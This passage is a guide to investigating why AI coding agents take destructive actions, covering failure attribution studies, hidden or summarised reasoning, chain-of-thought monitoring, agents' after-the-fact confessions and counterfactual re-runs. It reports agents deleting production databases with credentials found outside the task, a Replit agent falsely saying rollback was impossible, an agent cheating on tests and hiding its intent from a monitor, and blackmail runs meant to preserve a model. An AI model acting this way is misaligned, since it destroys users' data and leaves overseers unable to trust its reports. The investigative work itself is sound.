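If an agent breaks a user's rule that was still in its context, the obvious candidate for the step that caused the failure is the action that broke the rule. If compaction had already replaced the rule with a summary that left it out, the candidate is the compaction. The agent's outputs could be identical in both cases, but saved copies of the requests to the model would show whether the rule was still in the context.

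Letting the program rerun parts of the session raised the average score from 30.3% to 33.3%. On the 44 coding failures, the program got 15 correct answers instead of 13.

### How far people agree

The accuracy scores measure how often a program's answer matches the human annotators' answer, but the annotators don't always agree. Chen and colleagues measured agreement on TraceElephant with Krippendorff's alpha, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is the agreement expected by chance. Before discussing the cases, the annotators reached 0.72 on the responsible agent and 0.64 on the decisive step. They then reviewed the uncertain cases together and settled on one answer for each. A program marked wrong on the step may therefore have picked one that an annotator originally chose.

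*Rethinking Failure Attribution in Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) argues that many failures have several plausible attributions, and that language models' poor results in earlier studies are largely due to the limitations of benchmarks. This would explain some of the low scores on natural errors but not all of them, since models also do worse when inputs are missing from the same logs.

People agree much more on whether the agent or its surroundings caused a failure than on which step did. In *Verifying the Verifiers*, annotators of a software engineering benchmark judged whether the agent or a defect in the task was responsible for a failure. Their agreement was 0.929 on Cohen's kappa or a similar measure, where 1 is perfect agreement. An investigation can start with this question, because a team that can't yet agree on it is unlikely to agree on a step number.

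The same work found that weaker models answering this question blamed the task too often and constructed plausible defences of the agent. A plausible explanation of why the agent did nothing wrong therefore needs as much checking as a claim that it was at fault.

### What failed coding runs have in common

Studies of coding agents give an investigator some idea of where to look first. *Failure as a Process* (Zhao, Li and colleagues, 2026) covers runs by seven models in three harnesses on Terminal-Bench, a set of command-line tasks. The researchers annotated 1,794 runs by hand, covering more than 63,000 steps. Most failures came from epistemic errors, in which the agent was wrong about something it needed to know. The failures typically began within the first few steps and often stayed hidden until recovery was no longer possible.

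SWE-Agent's failures in TraceElephant cluster early in the log, which is a reason to read a log from the beginning even when the destructive command is near the end. Early errors can be harder to attribute. In logs from Magentic-One, a team of agents under a central planner, Chen and colleagues' program found 8% of the decisive steps that occurred in the first third of the log and 52% of those in the last third. For SWE-Agent, the position made little difference.

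Bouzenia and Pradel (2025), in *Understanding Software Engineering Agents*, split each step into a thought, an action and a result, then labelled how pairs of these parts were related. For example, they recorded whether an action carried out the thought before it and whether the next thought took the result into account. They labelled about 14,000 pairs, drawn from 40 trajectories for each of three agents.

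*Towards Risk-free AI Agent Deployment* (Huo, Pan and Roychoudhury, 2026) calls this the most systematic study of failures in single agents and reports that it identified recurring anti-patterns. Rafi and colleagues list the patterns that this study and related ones associate with failure: loops, actions that don't match the stated reasoning, and poor use of what the agent observed.

An investigator can look for the same patterns by hand. If a tool result contains an error but the agent treats the command as successful in its next thought, both records are worth examining closely. A loop is less informative about the cause, since an earlier problem often leads the agent to repeat itself.

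### Working from a list of suspects

Many attribution programs can rank all the steps in a log, and the top few steps are more useful than the top one alone. On another set of 126 natural failures, RecordRoute ranked the right step first in 37.46% of cases and among the top three in 77.78%. The second figure is high partly because the logs were short, averaging about nine steps, so three random picks would include the right step 34.60% of the time. Finding the right step in a log with hundreds of steps would be much harder.

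Reading the steps around the suggested one helps only some of the time. On Who&When's longer logs, the step FALAT suggested was within five steps of the right one in 43% to 53% of cases, depending on the model. Someone who read only five steps either side would have missed the decisive step in roughly half the logs.

It makes sense to read the suspect steps in chronological order, whatever their scores, because an early one may explain the others. For each, the investigator writes down what the agent should have done instead, using only the information it had at that point. If there was no better option, the problem probably started earlier or outside the agent. If there was a better option, the investigator searches the log for later commands that relied on the mistake. The investigator can rule out a step whose output was never used, even if the step looks foolish. If this rules out every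 suspect, the investigator should go back to the full timeline, because the step that caused the failure may not be on the list.

These programs rank only the steps in a log, so they can't identify other causes, such as the production password that someone had left in Wisp's old working copy. They may also miss a person's decision, such as Grigorev's agreement to run `terraform destroy`. The investigator has to add these possible causes from other records.

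If two candidate steps remain, the incident report should include both, with the change at each step that would have prevented the failure. In the deletion script example, either correcting the path at step 3 or reviewing the script properly at step 5 would have saved the files. If the team fixed only the path, the reviewer could still approve other dangerous scripts.

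## What the recorded reasoning shows about why the agent acted

The decisive step shows where a session went wrong, but the same step can have different causes. In the invented session about old build output, that step was the command `rm -rf build data`. The agent may have mistaken `data` for build output, or it may have had good reason to think the folder held something valuable and deleted it anyway. Most current models generate reasoning text before they act, so an investigator will naturally look there for the cause.

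The reasoning text may be missing from the log because the provider withheld it, encrypted it or replaced it with a summary. The text may also be there in full but omit something that influenced the action. Or the model may have arrived at the command without putting the relevant computation into words, so even a complete record would not include it. Better logging helps only in the first case, when the text exists but is missing from the log.

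### What the providers return

Anthropic, OpenAI and Google all withhold the raw reasoning text of the models they host.

Anthropic calls this text "thinking". According to its developer guide, *Thinking*, a response from Claude can contain thinking blocks, each with a text field and a signature. The signature is an encrypted copy of the full reasoning. The harness sends the signature back with later requests, and Anthropic's server decrypts it so the model can continue from its earlier reasoning.

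The text field contains at most a summary. A different model writes the summary, and the model that did the reasoning never receives it. On Opus 4.7 and later models, the field is empty unless the developer asks for summaries. Older logs may contain more, because Claude 3.7 Sonnet returned its full thinking, according to AWS's *Differences in thinking across model versions* (2026). Starting with the Claude 4 models, summaries replaced the full thinking.

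As of June 2026, developers using OpenAI's reasoning models can also request a summary, according to OpenAI's *Reasoning models*. OpenAI's *Better performance from reasoning models using the Responses API* gives safety as the reason for showing only summaries. The open-weight gpt-oss models, which anyone can run on their own hardware, are an exception. They output their raw reasoning in a separate channel, as OpenAI's *How to handle the raw chain of thought in gpt-oss* explains, so whoever runs the model can save it.

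Google returns "thought steps", each with an encrypted signature and sometimes a summary. Google's *Gemini thinking* notes that the summary may be empty even when the developer has turned summaries on, for example when the request needed little reasoning.

| Provider | Raw text from hosted models | Summary | What a developer gets without a summary |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Unavailable | Off by default since Opus 4.7 | Encrypted signature |
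| OpenAI | Unavailable | Off by default | Number of reasoning tokens; encrypted copy on request |
| Google | Unavailable | Off by default | Encrypted signature; number of reasoning tokens |

If the reasoning text field in a log is empty, the model may still have reasoned before it acted. Token counts are a better guide to whether it did. In one of OpenAI's examples, 1,024 of a response's 1,186 output tokens were reasoning. A high reasoning token count just before a deletion would show that the model had generated a lot of text first, but not whether any of it concerned the deleted folder.

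A model may also lack the reasoning from earlier in a session. If a developer switches from Claude Fable 5.1 to Opus 5.5 partway through, the API drops the reasoning from earlier turns, because Anthropic doesn't let Opus 5.5 read Fable's encrypted thinking blocks. If Fable's reasoning had identified `data` as customers' uploads but its replies hadn't mentioned this, Opus would continue without that information. The log names the model for each response, so an investigator can at least see that a switch took place.

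### What the coding tools keep

A harness can't save reasoning text it never received. In *The text in Claude Code's "Extended Thinking" output is not authentic*, a Claude Code user describes searching the session files for the agent's reasoning and finding a signature about 600 characters long but no text.

The setting `showThinkingSummaries` makes Claude Code request thinking summaries. It is off by default in interactive sessions, according to *UI & Display*, a third-party guide to the settings. *Claude Code Configuration*, a user's notes on the same settings, says this became the default in about version 2.1.69. It warns that programs that analyse transcripts can wrongly report that the model has started to think less, because newer logs may contain less thinking text. Turning the setting on after an incident doesn't recover the summaries for the session under investigation, because they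 never reached the machine.

Even with summaries on, some text in thinking blocks isn't reasoning. Before a tool call, Claude Fable 5 and several later models can write a progress update, which is a short note for the person watching. In Anthropic's example, the agent writes that it has found the cause of a login bug and is about to edit `auth.py`. Each update arrives in its own thinking block. When summaries are on, nothing distinguishes it from a summary of the reasoning, so an investigator could easily mistake the update for reasoning.

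In *Codex, I miss the reasoning summaries*, a thread on OpenAI's forum, a user reports that on 9 July 2026 empty HTML comments replaced Codex's reasoning summaries, including in the saved logs. A fix removed the comments but didn't bring back the detailed summaries. The user then sent the same puzzle to the same model through Codex's connection and through OpenAI's paid API, asking for detailed summaries both times. Codex's connection returned five headings, such as "Analyzing second weighing outcomes for 12-coin puzzle", while the paid API returned whole paragraphs.

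This comparison used one pair of runs, and the requests also differed in an option for how summaries are delivered, so it doesn't show why the results differed. It does mean that a Codex log from that summer may contain a heading like "Cleaning up build output" instead of an explanation.

### One deletion in three kinds of record

In the hypothetical deletion, an investigator who has only the agent's actions can establish that it named `data` in its command and had never looked inside the folder. Those facts don't show what the agent thought the folder was.

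A log with slightly more detail could settle that without any reasoning text. If the agent had read a build script that writes its output to `data`, a mistaken belief about the contents would be the likely explanation. If it had listed `data` and received the names of 400 customer photos, it would be hard to believe that the agent was mistaken about the contents. Tool results are good evidence here because they show what information the model had, and the model didn't write them.

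Now suppose the log also contains this summary: "Removing old output folders to free disk space." It seems to support the innocent explanation. But a summary that short could stand for either of these invented reasoning texts:

| Full reasoning text | What it suggests |
|---|---|
| "There is no clean script. The build probably writes to both build and data, so both can go." | The agent had a mistaken belief about `data` |
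| "There is no clean script. data might hold uploads, but the disk is nearly full and checking takes time. I'll remove both." | The agent noted the risk and went ahead |

Anthropic states that its summaries preserve the key ideas of the reasoning. Even if they do, a fair summary of a long text could leave out the one subordinate clause about uploads that the investigator needs.

The full text would distinguish between the two explanations, which call for different remedies. If the agent held the mistaken belief, the team could document which folders the build uses. If the agent had noticed the risk, more documentation might not have helped, and it would be better to block deletions outside `build`.

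Even the full reasoning text could leave out something that influenced the model. For example, an old line in the project's CLAUDE.md may have recommended clearing `build` and `data` whenever the disk was full, and the model may have followed that advice without mentioning it. The investigator should therefore check the context for anything that could have prompted the command, whatever explanation the reasoning text gives.

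### Telling a mistake from a choice

An agent acts on a mistaken belief when its action would have been acceptable if the belief had been true. It disregards an instruction when it breaks a rule in its context that clearly covers the action. It makes a deliberate choice when it has identified the harm and goes ahead. "Deliberate" here describes only how the action came about, not whether the model experiences anything.

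These observations would help to tell them apart in the case of `data`:

| Explanation | Evidence for it | Evidence against it |
|---|---|---|
| Mistaken belief | Something in the context suggested that `data` was build output | An earlier tool result showed what `data` contained |
| Disregarded instruction | A rule protecting `data` was in the context when the agent acted | Compaction had removed the rule, or the rule didn't clearly apply |
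| Deliberate choice | The agent mentioned the likely loss, or found a way round a block on deleting `data` | The agent had no information about what `data` contained |

The explanations can overlap. An agent may deliberately break a rule, or break it because a mistaken belief made the rule seem irrelevant.

An agent can violate an instruction without meaning to. In the Windows junctions case, Claude Code deleted files that the developer had told it to leave alone. It more likely misunderstood where the folders led than decided to ignore the developer, since it was clearing out a test environment and admitted the damage at once. In the Wisp case, the agent said in its ordinary visible text that it was running only read-only checks, so the investigators didn't need its reasoning to find the mistaken belief.

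Showing that the agent disregarded an instruction is harder. The investigator has to show that the instruction was still in the context and that the agent had enough information to recognise that it applied. Even then, the actions look the same whether the agent lost track of the instruction or overrode it. Reasoning text that mentions the instruction and argues for an exception would be strong evidence that the agent overrode it. If the text doesn't mention the instruction, both explanations remain possible.

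The omission of `data` from the agent's final report doesn't establish concealment. An agent that thought `data` was build output could have written that "the old build output is gone" and considered the report complete. Finding a way round a block is also ambiguous, since models typically try another approach after any rejection. It is better evidence of a deliberate choice if the agent was told in the rejection message that `data` held customers' files.

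### How often reasoning leaves things out

Anthropic's *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (2025) measured how often models' reasoning text omits something that influenced their answers. Models answered multiple-choice questions with and without a hint in the prompt, such as a remark that a professor favoured a certain answer. When a model switched to the hinted answer, the researchers checked whether its reasoning mentioned the hint. Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned it 25% of the time and DeepSeek R1 39% of the time.

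The researchers had the full reasoning text, so the omissions can't have been caused by summarization. They also trained a model in six settings that rewarded it for following a planted hint to a wrong answer. The model learned to exploit the hint on more than 99% of prompts, but in five of the settings its reasoning mentioned this less than 2% of the time.

If a hint gives away the answer, a model can easily use it without writing anything down. In *CoT May Be Highly Informative Despite "Unfaithfulness"* (2025), METR, a research organisation that evaluates AI models, tested whether this explained the low figures. It replaced the simple hints with clues that the models had to work through in several steps. When a model couldn't use a clue without reasoning in text, its text almost always showed that it had used the clue.

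Both experiments concerned question answering, but METR's distinction is also useful for coding sessions. Adding `data` to a deletion command takes no working out, so what led the agent to add it could easily be missing from the reasoning text. An agent that bypasses a permission check by finding a password, writing a script and scheduling it to run later probably has to plan these steps in words. Reasoning text is therefore likely to be more informative about elaborate misconduct than about a careless one-line command, which is the cause of many accidental deletions.

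*Monitoring Reasoning Models for Misbehavior and the Risks of Promoting Obfuscation* (Baker, Huizinga and colleagues, 2025), an OpenAI study, describes a coding agent that had learned to cheat on programming tasks, for instance by making a program exit before its tests could fail. A second model caught 95% of the cases when it could read the agent's reasoning and 60% when it could see only the agent's actions. But when the researchers penalised the agent for reasoning openly about cheating, it learned to hide its intentions and continued to cheat. How useful reasoning text is as evidence therefore depends partly on how the provider trained the model, which outside investigators usually can't check.

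OpenAI uses the term "monitorability" for how well an observer can predict a property of a model's behaviour, such as whether it cheated, from its reasoning. *Monitoring Monitorability* (Guan, Wang and colleagues, 2025) measures this with 13 evaluations in 24 environments. Its score combines two rates:

```text
score = (share of real cases flagged) × (share of other cases cleared)
```

An observer that flags 80% of the sessions with cheating and clears 90% of the honest ones scores 0.8 × 0.9 = 0.72. One that flags every session scores zero, because it clears none of the honest ones. Observers that read the reasoning did better than those that read only actions and final answers, and longer reasoning was generally easier to monitor. The evaluations cover many kinds of task, so the overall results aren't specific to coding agents.

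Newer models may be harder to monitor. In September 2026 OpenAI stated that the monitorability of GPT-6 Astra had decreased, so investigators shouldn't apply the encouraging results from 2025 to Astra without new tests. All these studies relied on raw reasoning text, which the outside investigators of the Hugging Face intrusion in July 2026 could read but ordinary customers can't.

### Computation that never becomes text

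Sometimes a model writes no reasoning before it acts. Claude's newer models determine whether a request needs thinking, and according to Anthropic, they produce no thinking block when they skip it. A deletion can therefore come directly after a tool result, with no hidden text for anyone to recover, including the provider.

Models that write out their reasoning still perform much of their computation internally. Anthropic's *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (2025) traces how Claude 3.5 Haiku added 36 and 59. One internal pathway estimated the answer while another worked out its last digit. When the researchers asked the model how it had done the sum, it described the standard method of carrying the one.

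The finding shows that a fluent, sensible account can describe a method the model didn't use, which is also a reason for caution about explanations an agent gives after the event. But the finding concerns arithmetic, so it doesn't show that every explanation of a shell command is equally inaccurate. Tracing methods like this also require access to the model's internals.

### Whether the logs finally record why

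Some practitioners are much more optimistic about reasoning logs. Seifried (2025), in *The Reasoning Revolution*, an article for the Cloud Security Alliance, argues that these logs finally show why something happened. A colleague asked him why he had created an entry two months earlier in Airtable, an online database. He didn't remember creating it. Airtable's audit log showed that the entry came from an access token he had set up for AI tools, so he searched his conversations with Claude for the entry's text.

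He found both his request and Claude's reasoning. He had asked for a project in "CINO Research", but Claude had chosen a database called "Research Initiative Tracker" because its tables for initiatives and proposals seemed more suitable. The analysis took 15 minutes.

The reasoning was useful here because it showed that Claude had knowingly picked a similar database and why that one had seemed right. An audit log would have contained only the new entry. But Seifried's own request explained most of what he wanted to know, and it would have been in the session log even without the model's reasoning. The incident also did no harm, so nobody had reason to ask whether the stated motive was the real one. A single case can't show how often stated motives are complete.

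*The text in Claude Code's "Extended Thinking" output is not authentic* takes the opposite view. The user who wrote the post argues that a summary isn't the reasoning that drove the agent's actions, and warns against promising anyone an audit trail based on it. The user also says the full text is available under an enterprise agreement. According to Anthropic's guide, however, no display setting returns the raw text, so customers should check with Anthropic before relying on that claim.

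If a company has promised a regulator a complete record of why its agent acted, another model's summaries of the agent's reasoning don't meet that promise. They can still help an investigation. If a summary mentions that the build writes to `data`, an investigator can check the build script, which is evidence that doesn't depend on the model's honesty or the quality of the summary.

The hint experiments suggest that a mention of an influence in the reasoning is fairly good evidence that the influence was present, especially if the log contains its source, but that the lack of a mention proves very little. An incident report can therefore state that "the agent's reasoning refers to the cleanup rule in CLAUDE.md", but it shouldn't state that "the rule played no part" just because the reasoning never refers to it.

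### Requiring a reason for every command

Martin Monperrus, a software engineering researcher, has proposed collecting the explanation at the moment of action. In his prototype, the shell tool has three required arguments. The model must supply the command, a reason in free text, and one of seven types:

| Type | Meaning |
|---|---|
| `collect-info` | Read something without changing it |
| `change-state` | Make a lasting change that is part of the task |
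| `test-hypothesis` | Check a belief that could turn out to be wrong |
| `verify` | Confirm finished work |
| `setup` | Install or prepare something needed for the task |
| `revert` | Undo an earlier change |
| `cleanup` | Remove the agent's own temporary files |

The type depends on the agent's purpose, so the same test command can count as `test-hypothesis` or `verify`. Tools that edit files require only a reason, because the type of action is clear from the tool. If the type is missing or the reason is shorter than 20 characters, the harness rejects the call and the model has to try again. For a `test-hypothesis` call, the agent must also state the belief and what would refute it. The harness writes each accepted call and its outcome to a journal on disk.

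The stated reason is also model output. A model that leaves an influence out of its reasoning text can also leave it out of the reason field, or give a plausible reason for a bad command. Monperrus acknowledges this and describes the reason as a claim about an intention, which may be false.

The field is still useful because the harness can compare the agent's label with the command. If the agent labels a command `collect-info` and the command contains `rm`, the harness can refuse to run it without knowing anything about the task. In the invented deletion, the agent might have labelled `rm -rf build data` as `cleanup`. An investigator could then search the log for a step where the agent created `data`, find none, and conclude that the label was wrong.

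The reason also stays readable because it is an argument of a tool call, which the provider doesn't encrypt or summarise. It appears in the local log beside the command. Claude's progress updates serve a similar purpose, but the model can skip them, and Anthropic returns only summaries.

In one of Monperrus's runs, a weaker model wrote in the reason field that a report should count four customers, although the instructions called for seven. It wrote this one call before the run ended, before the final check reported the error. He also gave a stronger model two small tasks, which it completed in 8 and 15 tool calls. These runs show that the format is workable, but not how often the reasons were true or whether the field reduced the agent's mistakes.

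The automatic check would probably have missed Wisp's database wipe, because the agent would presumably have labelled `prisma migrate diff` as `collect-info`, and nothing in the command's text looks like a deletion. But investigators could then have seen from the journal that the agent thought it was collecting information at the time of the wipe.

Requiring an agent to give a reason for each command uses extra tokens on every call. The wording also matters, because Anthropic warns that several of its models, including Fable 5.1 and Opus 5.5, may refuse requests to reproduce their internal reasoning in a reply. A team that adds a field for reasons would be safer asking what the command is for and what the agent expects it to change. An investigator can then compare the expected change with what is on the disk.

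## Asking the agent afterwards and running the session again

If the log doesn't show why an agent ran a destructive command, an investigator can ask the agent. That takes a minute and usually produces a clear answer, but the answer is only a hypothesis. To test a possible cause, the investigator can restart the session just before the command, change one thing and see whether the agent still runs it. This counterfactual re-run can take days to set up.

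### The PocketOS confession

PocketOS makes software for car rental companies. Live Science's *'I violated every principle I was given'* reports that on 24 April 2026, a Cursor agent running Claude Opus 4.6 deleted the company's production database with a single call to its cloud provider, Railway. The company's founder, Jer Crane, gives the fullest account in *An AI Agent Just Destroyed Our Production Data. It Confessed in Writing*.

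The agent was doing a routine task in the staging environment, a separate setup for testing, when it ran into a credential mismatch. It tried to fix this by deleting a volume, Railway's unit of disk storage. For that it needed an API token, a password that programs use, and it found one in a file unrelated to the task. Crane had created the token to manage web domains and didn't know it also allowed deletions. The agent sent Railway the command `volumeDelete` with the ID of a volume that held production data, and the whole thing took nine seconds.

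Crane then asked the agent why it had done this. The agent replied that it had guessed the deletion would affect only staging, and that it hadn't read Railway's documentation or checked whether the volume was shared between environments. It quoted its rules back to him and concluded, "I violated every principle I was given".

Crane describes this as the agent "on the record, in writing", but the model generated the answer after the deletion, from Crane's question and whatever was in the context by then. A model given the rules and the logged commands can accurately list the violations, whatever led to the deletion. A different model that had deleted nothing could have written much the same confession from the same log.

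The answer is still useful if the investigator takes it apart and checks each statement separately:

| The agent's statement | Where to check it |
|---|---|
| Its rules forbade guessing and destructive git commands | System prompt and project instruction files |
| Crane never asked for a deletion | The user's messages |
| It didn't read Railway's documentation | Tool calls before the deletion |
| It didn't check whether the volume was shared | Tool calls and results, starting where the volume's ID first appears |
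| It guessed that the deletion would affect only staging | Only text from before the deletion, if any mentions this |
| It wanted to fix the credential mismatch | Only text from before the deletion, if any mentions this |

Crane checked the first statement and found the quoted rules consistent with Cursor's documented system prompt and his own project rules. Only the last two statements are about the cause. The log might contain evidence against them, such as an earlier tool result that labelled the volume as production, but it can't confirm them unless the agent wrote something similar before it acted.

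The agent also overstated its fault in one part of the confession. The rule it quoted covers destructive git commands, but it had used Railway's API. It argued that deleting a volume is far worse than anything the rule mentions. That is sensible, but the agent only argued this afterwards, and it doesn't show that the agent had broken the rule as written.

More seriously, the quoted answer leaves out the token, without which the agent couldn't have deleted anything. Railway's own account, Abdelwahab's *Your AI wants to nuke your database. Guardrails fix that*, says that the token had the widest access Railway offers and that the API deleted volumes immediately, although the dashboard gave users 48 hours to undo the same action. In *Postgress volume lost*, a support thread about a volume that another customer lost on 13 April, a Railway employee quotes documentation warning that the API command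 was permanent. If the agent had read that documentation, it would have learned that it couldn't undo the deletion, but not necessarily which environment the volume belonged to.

The Verge's *PocketOS maker says an AI agent “deleted our production database”* advised readers to treat the details with caution, since some of them came from the chatbot. About 30 hours after the deletion, Crane posted that the backups had been lost with the volume and that he had restored a three-month-old backup. But Railway later recovered the data, and according to Abdelwahab, the deletion had only made the backups look unavailable.

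### What the Replit agent got wrong

Nobody has shown that the PocketOS agent's answer was false. In July 2025, a Replit agent deleted Jason Lemkin's production database during a code freeze. One of that agent's statements was false, which Lemkin discovered when he ignored it.

Hackaday (2025) quotes two accounts the agent gave of the deletion. In one, it told Lemkin that the database appeared empty and that "something happened between then and now that cleared the data". In the other, it admitted breaking an instruction in the project's `replit.md` file to make no more changes without explicit permission. Hackaday attributes the deletion to a database push command the agent had run. Both accounts fit an empty database, but the agent acknowledges its part only in the second.

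Lemkin also wanted to know whether he could get the data back. In posts of 18 July, which LatestLY reproduces, he wrote that the agent had said a rollback was impossible and that it had destroyed all versions of the database. He then reported that "the rollback did work". The Stack notes that Replit's quick-start documentation already described rollback as covering database changes. Fortune (2025) reports that Lemkin thought the agent had either made up its answer or didn't know about the recovery options. Five days after his post, Hackaday still reported that Replit had no rollback features and that everything was lost.

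One attempt was enough to test the agent's claim about rollback, but some of its other answers can't be tested. Tom's Hardware reports that the agent said it had "panicked instead of thinking" and, when asked, scored the damage at 95 out of 100. No log entry could confirm or refute a panic, so the phrase belongs in an incident report only as a quotation.

The way Lemkin asked probably mattered too. Goedecke notes in *Do not yell at the language model* that Lemkin even requested a grovelling apology letter to Replit's support team, and argues that forcing a model to admit its mistakes is a bad idea. A question like "Why did you ignore my instructions?" assumes that the agent ignored them, so the agent need only agree and elaborate. Asking "Which tool result identified this volume, and what did it contain?" gives the agent less to agree with, and the investigator can check the answer in the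 log.

### How well models explain their earlier actions

*From Deceptive Outputs to Deceptive Mechanisms* (Shkolnikov, 2026) uses a guessing game to show why a model's later answer is poor evidence of its earlier reason. A user tells a model to pick a secret number from 1 to 10 and reply only "DONE". Some turns later the user asks for the number, and the model says 7.

If we repeat the game with the model's randomness turned off until that last question and on for the answer, every game is identical up to the question, yet the answers can differ. So the number in any one game can't have been fixed beforehand. Shkolnikov uses the term "deferred commitment" for treating such an answer, or a later explanation of a choice, as proof that the choice or reason already existed.

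The log proves that the agent requested the deletion, so a deletion isn't quite like the secret number. But the log may not show why the agent requested it, and then the agent's later explanation is no better supported than the 7.

*Aligning to Illusions* (Wu, 2026) tested whether models notice when someone misdescribes what they did. Fifteen models each compared 200 pairs of replies and chose the better one. The experimenter then congratulated the model on choosing the other reply and asked what made that reply stronger. Nine models accepted the false premise in at most 1.5% of trials, while the other six did so in 4.1% to 33.0%. In a pilot example, DeepSeek-V3 picked reply B because A was "unhelpful and repetitive". When told that it had preferred A, it praised A as focused and clear.

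Wu then repeated the test with only a choice in the first turn, so the model had no earlier reasoning to look back at. The rate at which DeepSeek-R1 accepted false premises rose from 1.5% to 51.7%. Three other models also got significantly worse, but six still caught nearly every false premise. Many of the models are now old, so the exact rates may not apply to current agents. Compaction also removes earlier reasoning, so an agent that has only a summary of its work may be more likely to accept a false account of it.

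Pressure had a much larger effect. Across thirteen of the models, the median model abandoned its choice in 91.4% of trials when the experimenter described the choice correctly but pushed against it. An investigator who confidently states an answer can expect the agent to agree.

An agent's self-criticism isn't evidence that it understands its mistake either. *Which Answer Did the Seventeen-Year-Old Write?* (2026) asked six frontier models to judge writers' ages, revealed the right answers and collected the models' explanations. The models blamed the text or the setup in only 4 of 603 sessions. DeepSeek V4 was the most self-critical, mentioning stereotypes in 68 of 114 explanations, yet it had the lowest accuracy and the highest stated confidence in separate sessions. The paper concludes that such explanations are better read as plausible text than as a record of how the model reached its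 judgment. It didn't test whether a model would do better on another question in the same session after diagnosing its own mistake.

None of this proves that a model's account of itself is always wrong. *Training Language Models to Explain Their Own Computations* (2025) addresses the same concern, that an explanation can be plausible without describing what drove the decision, and examines whether training could make models' explanations more accurate. Until an agent has passed a test of whether its explanations are accurate, the investigator has to check them some other way.

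One way to test an agent's confession is to turn it into a prediction. *Do LLM Self-Explanations Help Users Predict Model Behavior?* (2026) applies this idea to explanations, scoring them by whether they help a reader predict the model's answers to altered questions. If the PocketOS agent deleted the volume because it mistook it for staging, it should delete the volume far less often when a tool result clearly labels it as production. Checking this requires running the session again.

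### Restarting the session before the command

Running the whole task again from the first prompt is a poor test. *Beyond Skill Evolution* (2026) points out that it is costly and hard to interpret, because the new run may diverge for reasons unrelated to the change. The method there keeps everything before the chosen step fixed and edits only the context at that step. For a destructive command, the procedure looks like this:

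1. Choose step t, usually the model response that contained the command, and write down the suspected cause.
2. Restore the context as the model received it at t, including the system prompt, tool definitions and any compaction summary.
3. Restore the files, environment variables and running services on a disposable machine, with stand-ins for remote services and no live credentials.
4. Continue many times with nothing changed. These runs are the control.
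5. Change one thing, such as the wording of an error message, and continue the same number of times.
6. Count the runs in which the agent requests the destructive command, and compare.

The harness doesn't have to execute the command, since the request is what the investigator is counting.

Step 4 is needed because the original session is only one run, which is not enough to serve as the control. An agent that deleted a volume once might not do it again even with nothing changed. Without a control, the investigator would attribute any difference to the change.

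*ReplayRCA* (Canale and Soulis, 2026) builds such a control into a benchmark. An agent works in the simulated back office of an online shop and fails a task. A second model picks one step and supplies a replacement action. The benchmark restores the state before that step, runs the replacement, and lets the original agent continue five times. It does the same with the agent's original action as a placebo, and the score is the difference between the two success rates. On 62 failures, the best of 13 models, Grok 4.7, scored 51.3 percentage points. For five of the failures, no model found a repair.

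*CausalFlow* (2026) uses a looser rule. It generates several replacements for a step and counts the step as a cause if at least one of them turns failure into success. If the agent sometimes recovers by luck, almost any step will count as a cause given enough attempts. When the later steps can't be executed, CausalFlow predicts their results, so the investigator is again relying on a model's judgment.

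### A worked example

In this invented case, an agent is deploying a test version of a shop when a tool returns the error "Volume corrupted, recreate before continuing". The volume is healthy, and the real problem is a wrong password. The agent deletes the volume.

The investigator suspects that a misleading error message led the agent to request the deletion, and restores the session to the point just after the message arrived. The investigator leaves the message unchanged in 50 runs. In another 50, the investigator replaces it with a neutral message of about the same length that states only that the operation failed. The agent requests the deletion in 18 runs with the misleading message and in 3 with the neutral one.

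```text
With the message:      18/50 = 0.36
Without the message:    3/50 = 0.06
Difference:            0.36 - 0.06 = 0.30
Standard error:        sqrt(0.36 × 0.64 / 50 + 0.06 × 0.94 / 50) = 0.076
95% interval:          0.30 ± 1.96 × 0.076 = 0.15 to 0.45
```

The interval is approximate, and the formula is somewhat inaccurate when a count is as low as 3. Newcombe's method, which is more accurate for small counts, gives 0.14 to 0.44. Both intervals are well above zero, so chance is an unlikely explanation for the difference.

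This is good evidence that the message made the deletion more likely for this model in this situation. The two rates also help estimate whether the message caused the deletion in the original session. About 36 of every 100 runs with the message would end in a deletion, compared with about 6 of every 100 without it. So at most 6 of those 36 deletions would have happened anyway, and the message made the difference in at least 30 of them, or five out of six. This estimate depends on the two rates, which are uncertain, and assumes that the restored session matches the original.

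The message wasn't enough by itself to cause a deletion, because the agent left the volume alone in 32 of the 50 runs that included it. It wasn't necessary either, because the agent deleted the volume three times without it. The experiment also doesn't show that the message was the only cause or the earliest. Taking away the agent's permission to delete volumes would have prevented every deletion in both sets of runs, and a team might reasonably fix that first. The counts also don't show how the model got from the message to the command.

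The result also depends on what replaces the misleading text. If the investigator had used an accurate error about the wrong password, the experiment would have measured whether a better message would have prevented the deletion. That may be more useful to know, but a large difference could then come from the new information as well as from removing the misleading text.

If the agent repeats the failed command during a "without" run, it will receive the misleading error that the run was meant to exclude. To prevent this, the stand-in service has to return the replacement message every time.

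### Resampling reasoning and history

*Thought Branches* (Macar, Bogdan and colleagues, 2025) applied the same approach to reasoning text, using a scenario in which models resort to blackmail, apparently to protect themselves. It took 20 blackmailing runs from each of four reasoning models and regenerated the text 100 times from each sentence onward. Sentences that laid out a plan affected the outcome more than sentences such as "My survival takes precedence over other ethical considerations", which had almost no effect.

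An agent can therefore state a motive plainly in its reasoning even when that motive has very little effect on what it does. Anyone reading only the transcript would probably have quoted the line about survival as the explanation.

Macar and colleagues also found that deleting a sentence once isn't always enough, because the model may write the same idea again later. They had to keep resampling until the idea no longer appeared. Handwritten sentences inserted to discourage blackmail had almost no effect, while sentences the model had generated itself in that context could have large effects. The models often ignored or quickly overwrote text that didn't fit the context.

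*The belief-action gap in language model agents* (2026) reports that transplanting reasoning that favoured a different action moved the agent's preference to that action, with a probability of about 60% to 67%. This seems to conflict with the result from Macar and colleagues, probably because this experiment measured the preference immediately, whereas they let the model carry on and correct itself. Adding an irrelevant sentence also changed the preferred action in 9.6% of cases, which shows why a neutral control is worth including.

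Before rerunning a coding session, an investigator can change more than the model's reasoning. *What if LLMs Ate Their Words* (2026) alters one of the model's earlier replies and replays the user's later messages unchanged, which works as long as those messages still make sense. Pakhomov and Nijkamp (2026), in *Attributing Agent Failures to Their History Needs an Executed Counterfactual*, describe an experiment on 590 compactions. After each one, the agent continued several times from the summary and several times from the less compacted version. An investigator could do the same to find out whether a rule lost in compaction explains a deletion.

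In a result they also cite, models explicitly corrected a wrong claim 23 to 93 percentage points more often when it was labeled as coming from a user or a tool than when the same words appeared as their own thought. Restoring the right text under the wrong role could therefore make a re-run unreliable.

### What can defeat a re-run

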